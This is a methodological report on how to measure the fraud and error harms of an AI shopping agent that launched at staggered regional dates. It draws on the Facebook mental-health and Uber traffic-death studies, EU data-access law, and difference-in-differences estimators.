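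Counts of cancelled bookings can miss the most expensive errors, because someone whose agent books the wrong hotel will cancel if it is free but may keep the booking if it isn't. Complaints to shops depend on people's willingness to complain, and an agent can write the complaint for them. The most direct measure is corrections inside the product, where a user undoes an action or tells the agent it got something wrong. Only the company has these records. They can show how often the agent errs, but they don't exist for people without the agent, so a regional comparison also needs an outcome that can be measured in both regions.

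All of these measures need a denominator, which is the number of times something could have gone wrong. Suppose the residents of a town make 1,000 online purchases a month, 20 of which are mistakes. After an agent becomes available, they make the same 1,000 purchases with the same 20 mistakes, plus 500 routine reorders, 5 of which go wrong. The number of mistakes has risen by 25%, but the rate has fallen from 2% to about 1.7%.

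Both figures are correct. The count per resident measures the effect of access, including harm from purchases that people would not otherwise have made. The rate per purchase measures how reliable shopping has become, but the launch changed what people buy as well as how they buy it. In this example, the rate fell although no existing purchase became safer. A researcher who wants to know whether the agent shops better than its user should compare similar purchases. To measure the total harm of a launch, it is safer to divide by the number of adults, which the launch doesn't change.

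### Well-being and the Facebook study

Some harms and benefits don't appear in transaction records. An agent might make its users anxious about their money, for example, or save them hours of tedious work. To measure these effects, researchers usually have to survey people about their mood, symptoms or satisfaction with life. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) instead measured the state of mind that people expressed in social media posts during the year before and the year after they engaged with an AI companion. This method is useful because posts already exist for the months before a launch. It is less reliable for studying agents, however, because the agent may have written the posts.

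*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined survey data with the staggered launch of Facebook at American colleges between February 2004 and September 2006, when the site opened to the general public. Students could join only with an email address from a college that had access, so each college was much like a region in a staggered regional launch.

The researchers assembled the dates when 775 colleges got access to Facebook. They took the first 100 from earlier studies and the other 675 from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which at the time listed the colleges added most recently. The copies were a day and a half apart on average, so most dates should be accurate to within two days.

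The study took its mental health data from the National College Health Assessment, a twice-yearly survey of students. It used all 17 waves from spring 2000 to spring 2008, with more than 430,000 responses. The researchers combined every question about recent mental health, from feeling hopeless to taking antidepressants, into one index. They put the answers on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights and expressed the result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores were spread before Facebook arrived.

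After a college gained access, its students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations relative to that of students elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.033. To interpret this figure, the researchers gave the same questions and an established depression questionnaire to a new sample of students, 507 of whom gave valid answers. Based on these answers, the effect corresponds to a rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect is also about 22% as large as the effect of losing a job on mental health.

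This is the effect of having access to Facebook, because the survey didn't record who used it. About 85% of students at colleges with access had an account, so if Facebook affected only its users, the effect on them was 0.085 / 0.85 = 0.10 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that if it affected only students without an account, the effect on them would have been about 0.57, which they consider implausible. Few agents will have uptake as high as Facebook's. With an uptake of 5%, an effect of 0.10 on users would change a region's average by only 0.005 standard deviations.

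As with fraud, the result could have come from people becoming more willing to report. If Facebook had made students more comfortable discussing mental illness, fewer should have skipped the questions about it, but the share of missing answers did not change. Reports of sexual assault and illegal drug use, which also carry a stigma, did not change either. Among the students most at risk, self-reported depression diagnoses, therapy and use of antidepressants also increased. These checks make it unlikely that a change in reporting alone explains the result.

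The researchers also note that their estimate covers only college students using an early Facebook without many later features. They add that it relies on what students said about themselves and cannot show whether people learn over the years to avoid the harm.

The choice of colleges to compare raises a more serious doubt about the study. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (Eckles, 2023) uses the study's own tables to point out that elite universities received Facebook first and many community colleges much later. Students in the first group already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. Without that group, the estimate falls to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040, and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance if the last group is dropped instead.

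Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could bias the average downwards, since students in that group had used Facebook longest and seemed more vulnerable to it. Eckles answered that greater vulnerability is a reason to doubt that the groups would have followed parallel trends. His objection is reasonable, but the estimates with and without the first group don't clearly differ. The study also compares students at the same college, in the same survey wave, who had had access for different lengths of time. This comparison doesn't depend on parallel trends between colleges, and it also showed worse mental health after longer exposure. Facebook probably did some harm at these colleges, but the size of that harm is much less certain than the estimate of 0.085 suggests.

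The study was possible only because college health professionals had developed the survey in 1998, six years before Facebook existed. Students therefore answered the same questions before and after the launch, and nobody had worded them with Facebook in mind. The researchers stopped at spring 2008 because the survey changed too much after that. The survey's age also meant that it contained no question about social media. Researchers studying agents face the same trade-off. A survey designed now could include detailed questions about Muse, but it could not measure how Canadians or Britons felt before Muse arrived. For that, researchers need surveys that were already running. They can add a question about agents to such a survey before future launches.

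### What an agent is worth to its users

Braghieri and colleagues caution that their results do not show that social media is harmful overall, because they did not measure benefits such as easier contact with friends and family. Makarin made a similar point in Hendrix's interview *A Causal Link Between Facebook and Mental Health* (2023), calling the benefits of social media relatively understudied. An agent that causes some fraud may also save its users a great deal of time, and a regulator who considers only the fraud will be too strict.

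One way to value the benefits is to ask users for the smallest payment they would accept to give up the agent for a month. To discourage exaggeration, a researcher can then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the user's figure, the user receives the offered amount and loses the agent for a month. If it is lower, nothing changes. Users therefore do best to answer honestly, since someone who would accept $10 but asks for $30 risks missing an offer of $20 that they would gladly have taken.

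Such payments don't always reflect how a product affects people's moods. Braghieri told Hendrix that in a 2018 experiment, he and other researchers recruited about 1,600 Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for a month. The main sample consisted of people willing to do so for $102. Those who left Facebook nevertheless reported fewer symptoms of depression. People may have overvalued Facebook out of habit, or it may have given them something that questions about depression don't measure. A study of an agent should measure both the payment people would require to give it up and its effect on their moods.

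It should also specify in advance how large an effect would matter. Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025) describes reactions to a later deactivation experiment, which recruited 19,857 Facebook users. A viral post called the experiment's results "shocking", while the Reason article found little evidence of harm in them.

Comparing harm with benefit requires a common unit, and money is the most convenient. Suppose 5% of adults use an agent and would each want $10 a month to give it up. For every 100,000 adults, the benefit is 5,000 × $10 = $50,000 a month. At the average IC3 loss for non-delivery, about $8,900, the 3 extra fraud reports from the invented example represent $26,700 in losses, so the agent seems worthwhile. But if only one in ten frauds is reported and all are the same size, the losses are $267,000. Unreported losses are probably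 smaller than reported ones, so the true cost may lie between the two. In this example, whether the agent seems worthwhile depends mainly on the share of frauds that are reported, which the launch comparison does not estimate.

The estimate of an agent's benefit can already include some of the losses it causes. A user who knows that the agent sometimes falls for fake shops will ask for less money to give it up, so subtracting those losses would count them twice. The user's price doesn't include harm to other people, so that harm has to be subtracted in full.

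### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Testing more outcomes makes researchers more likely to find an effect that isn't there. Suppose a study tests 20 unrelated outcomes, the agent affects none of them, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. As a check in the Facebook study, Braghieri and colleagues tested 13 characteristics that Facebook could not have changed. They found an apparent effect on one of them at the 10% level, about as many as chance alone would produce.

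Even without false alarms, a study's conclusion can depend on which outcome it measures. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* found that Change.org's writing tool changed the text of petitions but did not make them more successful. Measuring only the text would have made the tool look effective. AI agent companies and their critics both have reasons to prefer measuring some outcomes over others.

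Researchers should publish the list of outcomes they will measure before they see any data from after the launch. For Muse, they might choose monthly non-delivery reports per 100,000 adults as the main measure of fraud and express changes as percentages. They should also decide in advance how long to wait for late reports, since counting too soon would miss the most recent frauds. Combining related questions into one index, as the Facebook study did, leaves researchers fewer outcomes to choose between. They can examine other outcomes later if they label those results exploratory and report how many outcomes they tried.

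## Getting data on use as well as on access

A launch date shows when people could use an agent, but not how many did or what they used it for. Without data on use, a researcher can still estimate the effect of access, but will struggle to interpret a result of zero, because a harmless agent and an unused one look the same in a region's fraud figures. Research on Uber shows how useful such data can be and how it can mislead.

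### What Uber's launch dates could not settle

Uber reached American cities on different dates, and many researchers have used those dates to study whether ride-hailing affects traffic deaths. Ride-hailing could prevent deaths by giving drunk people an alternative to driving, or cause them by putting more cars on the road.

The studies reached different results. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2023) linked the arrival of ride-hailing to more traffic deaths, an increase that Insurance Journal's *Ridehailing Blamed for Rise in Traffic Congestion, Deaths* (2019) puts at about 3%. *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021) reviews other studies that found fewer deaths in California and New York City, or no change nationally. One national study found a rise or a fall depending on how the analysis was set up.

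Anderson and Davis first repeated the launch-date approach. They looked at fatal crashes involving alcohol and at all fatal crashes, each in four groups of cities, ranging from the first 10 that Uber entered to all roughly 100 in their data. Some of the eight estimates were positive and some negative, and none was statistically significant.

They then replaced the launch date with Uber's monthly trip counts for every census tract (an area with about 4,000 inhabitants) from July 2012 to January 2017. Since the median trip was about five miles long and crossed several tracts, they measured activity in each tract as a weighted average of trips starting within ten miles, with nearer trips counting more. Whether Uber had launched in a city explained only about 3% of the variation in this measure.

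With the trip data, the results became consistent. At 2019 levels of use, Uber reduced alcohol-related traffic deaths by an estimated 6.1%, or 214 a year, and all traffic deaths by 4.0%, or 494 a year. Two checks support these estimates. There was almost no effect between 8 am and 5 pm, when drunk driving is less common. Later growth in Uber trips also did not predict changes in alcohol-related deaths in the years before Uber existed.

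The size of the effect is less certain because it changed between versions of the paper. *Ridesharing and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, apparently an earlier draft, gives falls of 3.6% and 2.2%. The abstract of a later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), gives a fall of 5.4% in all traffic deaths in areas where Uber operates. The 4.0% in the 2021 abstract must also refer to the areas in the sample. The abstract describes it as a share of all American traffic deaths, but 494 deaths are only about 1.4% of the paper's yearly national average of 34,077.

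Anderson and Davis are right that the launch date is a poor proxy for ridership, but a study of the effect of access doesn't need one. The problem with their launch-date estimates was that they were imprecise. Between 2012 and 2016, Uber activity in their main sample averaged only 0.145 of its 2019 level, including the months before Uber arrived. The trip data imply that activity at the 2019 level lowers a tract's monthly chance of a fatal alcohol-related crash by 0.043 percentage points, so the average effect of a launch in those years was probably nearer 0.01 points. The launch-date estimates for these crashes had standard errors of 0.020 or more. They would almost certainly have missed a real effect of that size, so they are weak evidence against one.

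### Why data on use can mislead

People will choose whether to use an agent, just as they chose whether to take Uber trips. Suppose that an agent causes no fraud. In one city, where online shopping is growing quickly, 10% of adults start using the agent and monthly fraud reports rise by 6 per 100,000 adults. In another, where online shopping is growing slowly, 2% start using it and reports rise by 2 per 100,000. A regression of fraud on use would wrongly attribute an extra 0.5 reports per 100,000 adults to each percentage point of uptake.

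The bias can also go the other way. If users abandon an agent after hearing about a wave of fraud, use will fall where the harm was greatest, and the agent will look safer than it is.

Anderson and Davis had to assume that nothing else affecting traffic deaths changed along with the growth in Uber trips. They reduced the risk of this assumption being wrong by comparing tracts within the same state and month, which rules out the effects of state alcohol taxes and penalties for drunk driving. Their daytime check would reveal most other differences in road safety, but not a change that affected only nights, such as bars closing in one part of a city. The Uber result is more precise than the launch-date estimates but rests on a stronger assumption.

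For an agent, it is safer to compare provinces by whether the agent has launched there, and to use data on uptake only to convert the effect of access into an effect on users. A researcher can also check whether harm grew more in provinces where high uptake was likely before the launch, for example because many adults there already paid for a chatbot. Harm after the launch can affect actual uptake but not these predictions. But provinces with many chatbot subscribers may also have had faster growth in online shopping, so the comparison still relies on the assumption of parallel trends.

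Even a rough figure for use can show that a result is implausible. *VancUber* (Cairncross, Hall and Palsson, 2024) examines Vancouver, where British Columbia kept ride-hailing out until January 2020 to protect the taxi industry, not because of traffic deaths. The researchers compared Vancouver with a weighted average of cities that Uber had entered in 2013, choosing weights that made the average resemble Vancouver before that year. They estimated that ride-hailing would have raised traffic deaths by 92% in 2017, a statistically significant result. They did not believe this estimate because Uber and Lyft accounted for only 5.6% of the miles driven in the central counties of six large American cities in 2018. With so small a share, their cars would have needed more than 15 times the crash risk of other vehicles to cause such a rise. The confidence interval for the average effect over all years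 ran from a 30.6% fall to a 198.6% rise, which the researchers call uninformative.

Cairncross and colleagues also combined results from 56 articles on ride-hailing and concluded that its average effects on public transport, congestion and traffic deaths are all close to zero. This is debatable for traffic deaths, because the median estimate was a fall of 0.2% but the average weighted towards more precise studies was a fall of 5.4%. Neither differed significantly from zero, and five of the 12 studies of deaths found no significant effect. Ride-hailing may well have reduced traffic deaths in the United States, but the question is still open after a decade of research.

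How Anderson and Davis got their data adds some doubt. They received no funding from Uber and could influence what the company extracted, but Uber's staff made the final decision about what to release. To keep its trip numbers secret, Uber expressed them relative to one tract in San Francisco and left out New York City and Seattle, where public records would have revealed the true numbers. Although nothing here suggests that Uber altered the data, a company can choose which researchers get its data, and may favour those whose results it expects to like. Before they see any data, researchers who study an agent should therefore agree with the company on the exact tables they will receive and on their right to publish whatever they find.

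### The minimum dataset for an agent

A study of an agent needs a table with one row for each region and week. No single organisation holds all of the columns.

| Data for each region and week | Who holds them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| People with access, and people who gave the agent at least one task | Developer | Uptake |
| Tasks by type, including those that users corrected | Developer | Whether people use the agent for anything that could cause the harm |
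| Number and value of the agent's purchases | Developer, payment firm | Exposure to fraud and costly errors |
| Model version, features and safeguards | Developer | Whether the product changed during the study |
| Refunds, disputes and fraudulent payments, with or without an agent | Banks, payment firms | Harm |
| Fraud reports, with or without an agent | Police, consumer agencies | Harm that victims report |
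| Payment fraud across all firms | Financial regulators, central banks | Whether one bank's customers are typical |

The developer's data matter mainly in regions that have the agent, since use elsewhere should be close to zero. The records of harm must cover regions with and without the agent, and should begin at least a year before the launch so the researcher can see how fraud changes with the seasons.

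Use needs to be defined as carefully as fraud and error. An active user should be someone who gave the agent a task that week, because many people install an app and never use it. Absolute numbers are better than an index like Uber's. An index can show that use doubled, but a researcher can't divide harm by it to get a rate per user. The company should also assign users to the region where they live, so that it doesn't count a Canadian on holiday in London as a British user.

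The table should include the model version and safeguards because developers often update agents. If, four weeks after a launch, a developer began requiring approval for every purchase, a fall in fraud in the fifth week might reflect the new safeguard rather than users' growing experience.

Data from one developer may also miss competing products. Anderson and Davis had no data on Lyft, but its bookings were only 6% of Uber's in 2015 and 14% in 2016. Missing data on competitors would be a more serious problem for Muse in the United States, because rival products launched that autumn.

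Payment firms may be a useful source of data if a developer refuses to cooperate. Stripe, for example, should be able to count the purchases Muse makes through Link in each country and say how many led to a refund or dispute. Its figures would not include purchases Muse made with a card saved at a shop.

### Joining the records without exposing individuals

Most of the analysis needs no personal data. The developer, the banks and the police can each count their own records by region and week, and the researcher can match the totals. Data holders often delete small counts to protect privacy, but this can bias a study. If a bank removes every week with fewer than ten fraud cases, fraud looks more common than it is. It is better to combine weeks or neighbouring areas until the counts are large enough.

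Researchers cannot tell from totals whether fraud victims used the agent, and so whether it makes sense to divide the effect of access by uptake. To find out, someone has to match individual records. One way is for the developer and a bank to use a shared secret key to turn their customers' email addresses into codes. Both send the codes to an independent body, such as a national statistics office, and the bank marks the codes of customers who reported fraud. The body matches the two sets of codes and gives the researchers only the monthly number of frauds among users and among non-users.

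The independent body must not have the key, since anyone who has it can generate the codes for known email addresses and look those people up. The bank should also send codes for all its customers, not only victims, because the researcher needs to know how many people in each group were not defrauded. Some users will have given the bank a different email address, and the match will wrongly count them as non-users.

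### What the law gives researchers

No law that applied in December 2026 gave researchers a right to this whole dataset. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data, but this helps little here because an agent's tasks are private. For other data, a national regulator must vet the researchers and then send the company a request on their behalf.

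One AI assistant, ChatGPT, now falls under these rules. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI had until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Researchers therefore could not yet use Article 40 to get ChatGPT data in December 2026.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT researchers will be able to study. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Researchers would probably need to extend that argument to ChatGPT's agents to get data on them.

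Any request must concern systemic risks in the EU. Fraud has a good chance of qualifying, since Medienrat (2025), a Belgian media regulator, lists protection from online financial scams among the questions the new access could help answer. The Commission names users' mental well-being among the risks that designated services must assess. An agent's booking error, such as reserving a hotel for the wrong night, is harder to present as a systemic risk.

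Even a successful request may take a long time. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) reports from a conference talk that regulators had approved none by mid-September. This conflicts with Vermeulen and Lemoine's statement, less than two weeks earlier, that the organisation AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet received any data.

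Applicants need a data management plan, strict security and independence from commercial interests, but they don't need to be based in the EU. Regulators can also require them to work in a secure processing environment, as Van Bael & Bellis' *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025) explains. If a company objects that it can't provide the data, the regulator and the researchers have little opportunity to verify this, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*. The company may therefore keep some of the control that Uber had.

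It can be hard to know what data to ask for. Bruns describes companies' data catalogues as superficial so far. The risk assessments and audits that designated services must publish each year may reveal more about what a company measures internally. Scott and Jahangir (2026) have made these documents searchable in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

Article 40 also doesn't apply to a new agent outside a designated service until it has tens of millions of European users, and by then the gap between launches has usually closed. When the United States gets an agent first, the EU is the comparison region, so there is almost no European use to request data on. Article 40 would be more useful for studying an agent that a designated service launched in the EU before the UK, for example.

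Laws on AI incidents serve a different purpose. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure or breaches of fundamental rights law. A very large fraud might count as serious harm to property, but a typical fake-shop purchase would not. Researchers also have no general right to see the reports.

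California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretences committed by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, but if nobody dies or is seriously injured, a single incident must cause more than $1 billion in damage or losses. At the FBI's average loss for non-delivery, about $8,900, that would take more than 112,000 victims. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours but is also aimed at catastrophes. Neither law covers ordinary consumer fraud, so a lack of incident reports would not be evidence that an agent is safe for shoppers.

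### Voluntary data and surveys

The data that AI companies published in 2025 on use by country was too coarse to measure the uptake of an agent. Anthropic's Economic Index has the most detail on tasks. Its September 2025 edition compared the use of Claude across countries and came with publicly downloadable data, but it sampled conversations from a single week. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated the share of working-age people in each country who use AI, which is closer to uptake, but it combined many products. OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* described differences between richer and poorer countries but did not give weekly user counts for each country.

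Researchers can still use such data to predict where uptake of an agent will be high, or to choose regions that had similar levels of chatbot use before the launch. The data cannot show how many Canadians gave Muse a task in October 2026.

A survey can estimate how many people use the agent. Suppose a researcher asks 2,000 randomly chosen adults in the launched region whether they used the agent in the past week, and 5% say yes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 6%. In the invented example, there were 3 extra fraud reports per 100,000 adults. If that figure were exact and the launch had no effect on non-users, the effect on users would be between 50 and 75 extra reports per 100,000 users. That range is precise enough for most purposes, and the uncertainty in the figure of 3 will usually be much larger. Some people may not know whether the product they used counts as an agent,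 so the survey should name the product and describe what it does.

The researcher should run the survey during the gap between launches, since people soon forget which week they first used an app. The survey doesn't need the developer's permission. It could not replace the developer's records of tasks, model versions and safeguards, but together with weekly fraud reports from both regions it would be enough for a basic study.

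## Estimating the effect when regions start at different dates

If one region gets the agent and another does not, a researcher can estimate the agent's effect on fraud with the four-number subtraction from the invented example. Many launches are more complicated. Muse reached the United States, Canada, the UK and the EU on four different dates, so a region that lacked it in October could have it by the end of November. For many years, researchers analysed such data with a single regression, whose estimate can be zero even when the agent increased fraud in every region it reached.

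### The two-way fixed effects regression

The two-way fixed effects regression has one constant for each region and one for each period:

Y(r, t) = a(r) + m(t) + β × D(r, t) + e(r, t)

Here Y(r, t) is the number of fraud reports per 100,000 adults in region r and month t. The constant a(r) accounts for whatever keeps reports in region r permanently high or low, and m(t) accounts for whatever changes reports equally everywhere in month t, such as a shopping season. D(r, t) is 1 if region r has the agent in month t and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β is the estimated effect of access, and e(r, t) is the part of Y(r, t) that the other terms leave unexplained. Software finds the constants and β that minimize the sum of the squared e(r, t).

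With two regions, two periods and one launch, β equals the difference-in-differences estimate, which was 3 in the earlier invented example. Baker and colleagues explain in the 2026 journal version of their guide that this equality seemed to justify using the same regression for more complicated designs.

Suppose the agent reaches an early region in month 2 and a late region in month 3. It adds 1 report per 100,000 adults in its first month in each region. In its second month in the early region, it adds 3 because more people are using it.

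| Reports per 100,000 adults (invented) | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region without the agent | 40 | 42 | 43 |
| Extra reports from the agent | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Early region, observed** | **40** | **43** | **46** |
| Late region without the agent | 30 | 32 | 33 |
| Extra reports from the agent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Late region, observed** | **30** | **32** | **34** |

The parallel trends assumption holds exactly, since without the agent fraud reports would have risen by 2 and then by 1 in both regions. The agent increases fraud reports wherever it is available, by an average of (1 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 1.67, but the regression gives β = 0.

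This is because β is the average of two comparisons. From month 1 to month 2, reports rose by 3 in the early region and by 2 in the late region, a difference of +1. This comparison is valid because the late region did not have the agent in either month.

From month 2 to month 3, reports rose by 2 in the late region, which had just launched, and by 3 in the early region, a difference of −1. The early region serves as the control here, although it had the agent in both months. Its rise of 3 includes 2 reports from the agent's growing effect, so subtracting that rise turns the late region's true effect of 1 into 1 − 2 = −1. The average of +1 and −1 is 0.

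Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, call such uses of already launched regions "forbidden comparisons". For two regions and three months, they show that

β = effect in the early region in month 2 + ½ × effect in the late region in month 3 − ½ × effect in the early region in month 3.

In the example, this is 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. Because the last effect has a negative weight, more harm in the early region in month 3 lowers the estimate. If the agent had added 5 reports there instead of 3, β would have been −1, and the agent would have seemed to prevent fraud.

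The weight is negative because β depends only on the part of D(r, t) that the region and month constants cannot predict. The early region had access in two thirds of the months, both regions had it in month 3, and the average over all regions and months was one half. The constants therefore predict access of 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6 for the early region in month 3. Its actual access was 1, which is less than predicted, so the regression treats the early region as a control in that month.

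The problem would disappear if the effect were constant. With a steady effect of 1, reports in the early region would have risen by only 1 from month 2 to month 3, and the second comparison would have correctly given 2 − 1 = 1. But an agent's effect will probably change, because uptake grows, victims report frauds weeks later, and developers add safeguards. Forbidden comparisons make the estimate too low when harm grows after a launch and too high when it shrinks.

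### Estimating each launch separately

Callaway and Sant'Anna proposed a remedy in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). They group regions by launch date and estimate a separate effect for each group in each month:

Effect(g, t) = [Y(g, t) − Y(g, g − 1)] − [Y(N, t) − Y(N, g − 1)]

Here g is the month a group launched, so g − 1 is its last month without the agent. Y(g, t) is the group's average number of reports in month t, and N is the set of regions that still lack the agent in month t. Each estimate is an ordinary difference-in-differences calculation, and no region that already has the agent serves as a control.

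In the two-region example, the formula gives (43 − 40) − (32 − 30) = 1 for the early region in month 2. It gives no estimate for month 3, when both regions have the agent. Suppose there is also a third region, which does not get the agent in these months and has 20, 22 and 23 reports. The method can then recover all three effects:

- Early region, month 2: (43 − 40) − 2 = 1, since reports rose by 2 in both regions without the agent
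- Early region, month 3: (46 − 40) − (23 − 20) = 3
- Late region, month 3: (34 − 32) − (23 − 22) = 1

The two-way fixed effects regression on these three regions gives 1, still well below the true average of 1.67. Adding the third region removes the negative weight, but the regression now gives zero weight to the early region's effect in month 3, the largest of the three effects.

The researcher then has to average the separate estimates, and the right weights depend on the question. Weighting each region and month equally gives 1.67. If the early region has nine times as many adults as the late one, weighting by adults gives (9 × 1 + 9 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 19 = 1.95. A regulator interested in the total harm from a launch should prefer weights based on the number of adults. The choice of weights can change the result a great deal when regions differ in size. According to Baker and colleagues, California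 had 27.7% of the adults in the 22 states that expanded Medicaid in 2014.

Another option is an event study, which gives a separate estimate for each month before and after launch. In the example, the average effect is 1 in the launch month and 3 a month later. Only the early region contributes to the second figure, because the data end before the late region's second month. If the agent had added 3 reports in the early region in both months and 1 in the late region, the estimate would still have risen from 2 to 3, even though the effect did not grow in either region. A researcher can avoid this problem by including only regions observed for the same number of months after launch.

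The comparison group can include every region that lacks the agent at the time, or only regions that never get it during the study. Baker and colleagues prefer the larger group for Medicaid, and *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) points out that it may give more precise estimates. Regions still waiting for an AI agent will also often be more similar to regions that have it than regions that never will. China, for example, is not getting Siri AI, and fraud there may follow quite different trends from fraud in the United States. But if the company timed a region's later launch in response to fraud there, the researcher should leave that region out.

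### Other estimators, and when the choice matters

Sun and Abraham's estimator fits one regression with a separate coefficient for each launch group in each month before or after its launch, then averages the coefficients, weighted by group size. The comparison is usually with regions that never launch or, if there are none, with the last group to launch. When the comparison regions never launch, Sun and Abraham's estimates are identical to Callaway and Sant'Anna's, so the choice between the two estimators depends mostly on which regions to use for comparison.

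Borusyak and colleagues recommend imputation, which first estimates the region and month constants using only observations without the agent. The sum of a region's constant and a month's constant then predicts what would have happened in that region and month without the agent. In the example with three regions, the predictions are 42 and 43 for the early region in months 2 and 3, and 33 for the late region in month 3. Subtracting these from the observed 43, 46 and 34 gives effects of 1, 3 and 1, the same as before.

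With real data the two methods can disagree, because imputation uses all the months before launch as its baseline, while Callaway and Sant'Anna's method uses only the last one. Suppose the gap in fraud reports between a launched region and a comparison region was 8, 9 and 10 in the three months before launch and 13 afterwards. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method estimates an effect of 13 − 10 = 3, while imputation subtracts the three-month average and estimates 13 − 9 = 4. If the gap was widening by 1 a month for other reasons, it would have reached 11 without the agent, so the true effect is 2 and imputation is further off. If the gap was only fluctuating, the average is the better baseline, since the last month may have been unusual.

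Even with a single launch date, the choice of baseline can change the estimate considerably. In the Medicaid data, measuring from 2013 alone gives an average fall of 0.70 deaths per 100,000 adults a year in the states that expanded in 2014. A regression that measures from the average of all years before the expansion gives a fall of 2.53 (Baker and colleagues).

If parallel trends held throughout the earlier months, imputation can be much more precise. When Borusyak and colleagues estimated how American households spent tax rebates, Sun and Abraham's method gave confidence intervals 2 to 3.5 times as wide as those from imputation.

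The choice of method sometimes changes the conclusion. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to replicate 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching from two-way fixed effects to Callaway and Sant'Anna's method reversed the sign of 14.9% of the estimates, and switching to imputation reversed 12.0%. Most of these reversals could have been noise, because the two estimates had opposite signs and differed significantly in only 3.9% of cases for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method and 2.8% for imputation. Standard errors were also larger than with two-way fixed effects, by an average of 40% and 9% respectively.

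Hull concludes that negative weights may be a less serious problem in practice than in theory, but his evidence is less reassuring for AI agents than for economics in general. Negative weights made up only 1.4% of the total absolute weight in the typical regression he examined, compared with 0.5 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 25% in the example with two regions. He also found that switching to imputation reversed the estimate's sign less often when more units, such as counties or firms, never received the treatment, but many agents eventually reach nearly every region. Finally, his comparisons left out analyses with fewer than about ten independent groups, so they would exclude a study of Muse in four regions.

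The newer methods avoid forbidden comparisons, but they also have trouble when there are few regions. Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions*, simulated the staggered introduction of a health payment programme and tested four of these methods, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's and Sun and Abraham's. All four tended to do worse when few groups adopted the programme.

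Estimating the effect with several methods is easy and shows whether the choice of method matters. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, used two-way fixed effects, imputation, and Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method is a sensible default for a regional launch because it needs the weakest assumption about the months before launch. If the other estimates differ greatly from it, the researcher should find out which months or comparisons explain why.

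### After the last region launches

Once every region has the agent, no estimator can create a comparison region. When this happens, Baker and colleagues drop all data from the last launch onwards and use the last group to launch only as a comparison. In the example with two regions, this leaves only the first month's effect of 1, so the larger effect in month 3 can't be estimated.

The same applies to Muse, which has been available in all four of its launch regions since it launched in the EU on 7 December 2026. Comparing those regions can therefore measure Muse's effect on Americans for at most 90 days. Both the UK and the EU can serve as comparisons for most of September and October, but only the EU can after the British launch in November. Researchers should date each fraud by when it happened, if the records allow it, because a November fraud that a victim reports in January still belongs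 to the period with a comparison region.

The two-way fixed effects regression still produces an estimate in this situation, but it assumes that the effect is the same in every region and month. *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (Kwon and Sun, 2026) relaxes this assumption. The researcher specifies how widely the effects might vary, measured by their standard deviation, and the method calculates a confidence interval that allows for that much variation. Repeating this with larger values shows how much variation would make the interval include zero. The method does not estimate the amount of variation, so the researcher has to justify a plausible range, for example from earlier launches.

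Later data can also set a lower limit on the harm. From month 1 to month 3, reports rose by 6 in the early region and by 4 in the late region. Under parallel trends, the difference of 2 is the agent's effect in the early region in month 3 minus its effect in the late region that month. If the agent did not reduce fraud in the late region, it must have added at least 2 reports in the early region, where the true figure is 3.

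### Absolute or proportional change

The calculations above all assume parallel trends in absolute terms. In the original two-region example (40 to 46 against 30 to 33), assuming parallel trends in percentage terms instead lowered the estimate from 3 extra reports to 2. Researchers usually express the proportional estimate as a ratio:

(46 / 40) / (33 / 30) = 1.15 / 1.10 = 1.045, or 4.5% more reports than the 44 expected.

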